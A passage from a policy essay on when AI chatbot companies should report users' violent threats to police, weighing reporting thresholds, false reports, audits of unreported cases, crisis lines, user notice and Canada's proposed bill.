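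Darren Zhou's messages named a victim, a place, weapons and a deadline, so the framework would have required a report to the police. The user who told Claude about taking explosives to Anthropic's office that afternoon made a specific, imminent threat, but Anthropic's analyst didn't find it credible, so the company could have decided whether to report it. By OpenAI's account, the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chats in June 2025 showed no "credible and imminent planning", so the framework would have allowed OpenAI to ban her without reporting her to anyone, as it did.

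That is a serious weakness in a rule meant for cases like hers. Requiring a threat to be credible, specific and imminent resembles OpenAI's old test, and probably means that companies report only when the chance of an attack is in the tens of per cent. A company that reports only when an attack is at least as likely as not treats a missed killing and a needless police visit as equally bad. The framework's defenders could answer that police can act at once on threats that meet all three conditions, that American law clearly allows companies to disclose them, and that a warning or a ban may be enough in weaker cases. How serious the weakness is depends largely on whether the framework also lets providers call the police in those weaker cases, or only lets them take their own measures, such as bans.

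Another objection is that a provider could write a policy of reviewing conversations only when somebody complains, follow it perfectly and almost never see a threat. The framework can't prevent this without a minimum standard for detection. A general duty to monitor would prevent it, but providers would then be searching everybody's conversations because the law required it. Lior warns that an overly broad duty could encourage surveillance and in some situations breach the Fourth Amendment. Publishing the policy also gives plaintiffs promises to sue over, which encourages providers to word it vaguely.

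The crisis-line route also has problems. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* presents the argument that companies facing liability will push the 988 number by reflex to protect themselves, whether or not it helps the user. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* notes that 988 treats the police as a last resort, but that fear of intervention without consent still keeps some people from calling. If people believed that a chatbot company could pass a violent remark to the crisis line, which could then pass it to the police, some who had no wish to hurt anyone might stop calling 988. The route makes most sense for users like Zhou, who wrote about suicide as well as murder, and for them it should supplement a police report.

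Some law-enforcement officials want more than the framework offers. AP reports that the 21 prosecutors who wrote to AI companies in December asked for human review of high-risk conversations about firearms, referral of serious threats to police or mental-health crisis teams, and audits of firearm policies for as long as the service exists. They criticised OpenAI for having no mandatory policy of alerting police when users indicate a plan to harm others. The privacy group EPIC would instead require police to get a warrant before seeing chats.

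### Someone between the company and the police

A specialist agency could read companies' reports and pass on only those that need an officer. A false report would then do less harm to both society and the company, because a harmless user would get a quiet assessment instead of a police visit. In the invented units, if F fell from 10 to 1 for society, the best threshold would fall from about 1% to about 0.1%. It would then be right for companies to send more reports, so a rise in reports after the agency opened would not be a sign of failure.

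The evidence from existing agencies is mixed. Italy's financial intelligence unit fell badly behind with bank reports and recovered only with new staff and software. NCMEC identifies urgent child-abuse cases quickly, but for months it failed to hold back Meta's less serious reports. An agency also has its own reason to pass on too many reports, since the public would blame it for any attacker it had dismissed.

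Diab doubts that an agency would solve the problem, partly because it would still be judging fragments of text. This objection would be weaker if the agency could check police and gun-licence records, which no company can do. That access would make the agency more accurate but also more intrusive. Diab would rather see governments negotiate agreements with the other big AI companies, like the one Canada reached with OpenAI.

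In the United States, the emergency exception lets companies give messages only to government bodies. The agency would therefore have to be part of the government, unless Congress added an exception like the one for NCMEC.

Police1, a website for American police, describes a version that relies on the user's cooperation. The chatbot detects language about self-harm or imminent danger and offers to connect the user to a live crisis counsellor. The counsellor receives a short summary of the conversation and any safety information the user has agreed to share, then tries to calm the situation, brings in a mobile crisis team or calls 911. The emergency call centre works as before, but the caller knows more. This could work well for people who want help, but someone planning an attack can decline the offer.

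### Feedback from police and audits of silence

Feedback from police improves the provider's estimate of p, the chance that the danger is real, without changing M or F. Snap's reports seem to have become more useful as the company refined its criteria, although this is based on one task force's impression. A company that learned only from feedback would probably report less over time, because police can tell it which reports wasted their time but can't tell it which threats it should have reported until somebody has been attacked.

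Audits of unreported cases correct that. They also let a regulator raise M without waiting for deaths, by charging the company for serious cases that its reviewers nearly reported and should have. Companies would object that audit findings would help the people suing them. A law could keep the findings out of private lawsuits, but this would hide useful evidence from victims' families. Auditors whom the company picks and pays would have a reason to be lenient, so the regulator should choose the auditors.

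OpenAI has promised something similar for its old cases. Diab reports that in March the company assured Canada's AI minister it would review past cases under its new criteria to see whether it should report any. The minister also planned to ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine OpenAI's model and report back. A company that reviews its own files once may find attackers it overlooked, but nobody outside will know how many it found or how thoroughly it searched.

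Under the Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), the text of Bill C-34, outsiders couldn't do this work either. The regulator could accredit research organisations and order companies to give them data listed in the companies' inventories. But a chatbot's inventory leaves out the content of conversations, and section 61 forbids companies to tell researchers anything about the circumstances in which they notified police. Both limits protect people's privacy and criminal investigations. An amendment could let a few auditors read cases while still keeping the conversations from other researchers.

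### What to publish, and what to tell the user

Publishing reporting criteria and counts affects companies through their reputations. Customers and lawmakers can then compare companies, which could raise or lower any of the costs in the formula, depending on what the public thinks of the figures. Publishing counts alone tends to make companies compete on the wrong measure, as when platforms advertised how many child-abuse reports they had sent.

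American laws on chatbots and suicide show the difficulty on a smaller scale. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* notes that most of the laws requiring a protocol for suicidal users also require companies to report total referrals. In testing, one chatbot treated a remark about wondering about death lately as philosophical and offered no crisis resources. A low number of referrals may therefore mean either that few users were in danger or that the software missed them. California's pending bill would add more useful information by requiring a human moderator to record the decision in each case that paused a conversation.

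Publishing the cues that trigger a review would help attackers avoid them. A company could instead publish the kinds of harm it reports, roughly how likely harm must be before it acts, who decides, and how long a decision usually takes.

Telling users, once it is safe, that a provider has reported them would raise F because more mistakes would come to light. It would also reduce the harm those mistakes do, since a user could correct a false record or explain a message. Anthropic reversed about 11% of the bans that users appealed against, so it evidently finds some mistakes when it looks again. But Google rejected an appeal from the father it had reported over medical photographs, even after the police had cleared him. Appeals should therefore go to somebody outside the company who has the power to have an account restored and a correction sent to the police.

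Deciding when to tell users that they were reported to police is difficult. Notice could endanger a former partner, let a suspect destroy evidence, or frighten a person who would otherwise never have known that police had read their messages. One workable rule would be to notify the user after a year unless police asked a judge for more time. In Canada, a company that uses the emergency route in the existing privacy law must tell the user in writing without delay. Under section 36 of the country's new bill, a social media company that tells users what it did about flagged content could not mention a report to police, and the ban has no end date. Section 36 doesn't apply to chatbots, so a company that used the emergency route would still have to tell a chatbot user, but a company that reported a suspected crime would not have to.

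### One design, three providers

Several of these remedies fit together. Suppose that a law did four things:

- It required providers to have trained people read flags for serious violence under a written policy, and imposed a large penalty on those that didn't.
- It protected reports that a person had read, and no others.
- It had outside auditors sample the unreported cases that came closest to being reported, and charged the provider for the serious ones.
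- It required written reasons for every report, feedback from police and delayed notice to the user.

With the invented numbers, a false report that a person had read would cost the provider 1 unit. The audits would replace any heavier fine and add an expected cost of 95 for each serious case that reviewers had seen but not reported. If auditors read only one close call in ten, the charge for each such case they found would have to be 950.

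The table includes the unregulated provider and the pressured provider from the formula. The third provider is the unregulated one after a publicised attack, when the embarrassment of another miss has risen from 5 to 200 and each report also brings bad publicity, counted as 3.

| | Costs today | Threshold today | With F at 1 | With F at 1 and the audit charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregulated | M 5, F 10 | 67% | 17% | 1.0% |
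| Unregulated, after a scandal | M 200, F 10, K 3 | 6.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Pressured | M 500, F 0.1 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

The thresholds all end up close to society's 1%, although one started far below it and two far above it. The design raises the pressured provider's costs for false reports and lowers its costs for misses. It protects the other two when they report carefully and gives them a new reason to report.

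The provider would also no longer gain from forwarding flags in bulk. An unread report has no protection, so its F can stay at 10. The provider would then forward an unread flag only if the danger were at least 9% likely to be real, and for the average flag that probability is 0.09%.

Without a penalty for having no process, the other rules would encourage companies to switch off their detectors. If reading each of the 120,000 flags costs 0.05 units, the unregulated provider spends 6,000 on reading and loses another 2,360 on false reports, undetected attackers and misjudged cases. If it switches the detector off, it loses only 600 in embarrassment. The penalty must therefore cost it more than 7,760, which is about 80 times the charge for a single miss.

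Reputation could still distort the thresholds. If each report cost the unregulated provider 3 units in bad publicity before any scandal, its threshold under the design would be 4%, and it would not report cases with a 2% or 3% chance of being real. A regulator can't observe that cost directly, but auditors would find too many serious cases among the close calls. The regulator could then raise the audit charge, which in this example would have to go from 95 to about 394. Regulators therefore don't need to know a company's costs, as long as they can measure its mistakes and keep adjusting the charge. Somebody still has to decide how bad a needless police visit is compared with a killing, which is a political choice.

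### Mandatory, permissive and process-based rules

A process-based rule regulates how a company decides whether to report a threat but leaves each decision to the company. The design above is a process-based rule with audits added.

| | Mandatory rule | Permissive rule | Process-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed threats | Fewer among the cases a company knows about | Depends on reputation; possibly many until a scandal | Fewer if auditors read unreported cases; otherwise depends on the company's policy |
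| False reports | More, especially with full immunity | Few at first, perhaps many after a scandal | Limited by human review and by the cost of careless reports |
| Privacy | Police receive more conversations | The company chooses what to read and disclose | Police receive fewer conversations, but auditors read some |
| Incentive to look | Weak if the duty begins only with knowledge | Comes from reputation and other business reasons | Strong only if having no process is expensive |

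The best evidence for a mandatory rule comes from Western Australia, where authorities identified twice as many abused children after reporting became compulsory for certain professions. Those professionals met the children in person, so the result may not apply to companies reading text from strangers. Van Dort would keep the duty and add expert screening, which would partly solve the problem of false reports. The evidence for permissive rules is thin, because Edwards's estimate of their effect on homicide was too imprecise to show that they are safer. OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shows how a permissive rule can fail.

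Almost no evidence exists on process-based rules for threats of violence. Canada's bill would be the nearest test. Its guidelines on notifying police would also cover what information to send and how, which could prevent cases like the one in August, when Anthropic reported a threat against its chief executive but withheld the messages.

Much of the bill's effect depends on rules that don't exist yet. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called it an important first step whose effectiveness depends on the details, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026). Geist criticises MPs for leaving dozens of key issues to regulations. One MP defended this by claiming that settling them all would take a 1,500-page bill. Some flexibility is sensible because regulators will have to adjust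 the threshold, but it may also give companies, which can afford to lobby the regulator for years, more influence over the threshold than Parliament has.

### Small companies and companies in several countries

A chatbot with a million weekly users, and the same rates as the imaginary one, would have about 100 false flags and a one in ten chance of having at least one attacker. One person could read the flags in about 17 hours. The problem is the fixed costs, because the company would still need a policy, a lawyer, an annual audit and somebody on call at night. Its reviewers might also never see a real case, and so never learn to recognize one. Small companies could share a review service, which would pool experience as well as costs.

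Canada's bill would mostly exempt small services. It would cover chatbots whose number of users exceeds a threshold set by regulation, and smaller ones only if the government designates them as posing a significant risk. An exemption makes sense for harmless niche products, but users banned by a large company may move to an exempt service. Anyone with a good enough computer can also run a downloadable model at home, where no company sees the conversation. Small companies that do fall under the bill would face a disproportionate risk, because the maximum penalty is never less than C$10 million, which is twice the annual revenue of a company that takes in C$5 million.

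Providers that operate in several countries have conflicting duties. If a user in Germany threatens to kill someone, European law may oblige an American company to tell German police promptly, while American law may forbid it to send them the messages. The company can go through the FBI, as OpenAI did in the Brazilian case, but that takes time. A modest fix would be a treaty or an amendment that lets companies send the messages directly to vetted foreign police in an emergency. The police would need to be vetted because a government could use the same channel to find its critics.

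A global company should set different thresholds in different countries, because the harm of a false report depends on the police who receive it. If officers in some country were likely to beat or jail a harmless user, F for society might be 100 instead of 10, and the right threshold there would be about 9%. The cases that the imaginary chatbot's reviewers passed on, 7.5% of which were real, should go to the police in Canada but not in that country. A single threshold would be simpler, but the company would probably choose the lowest that any important regulator accepts, which could be too low for such a country.
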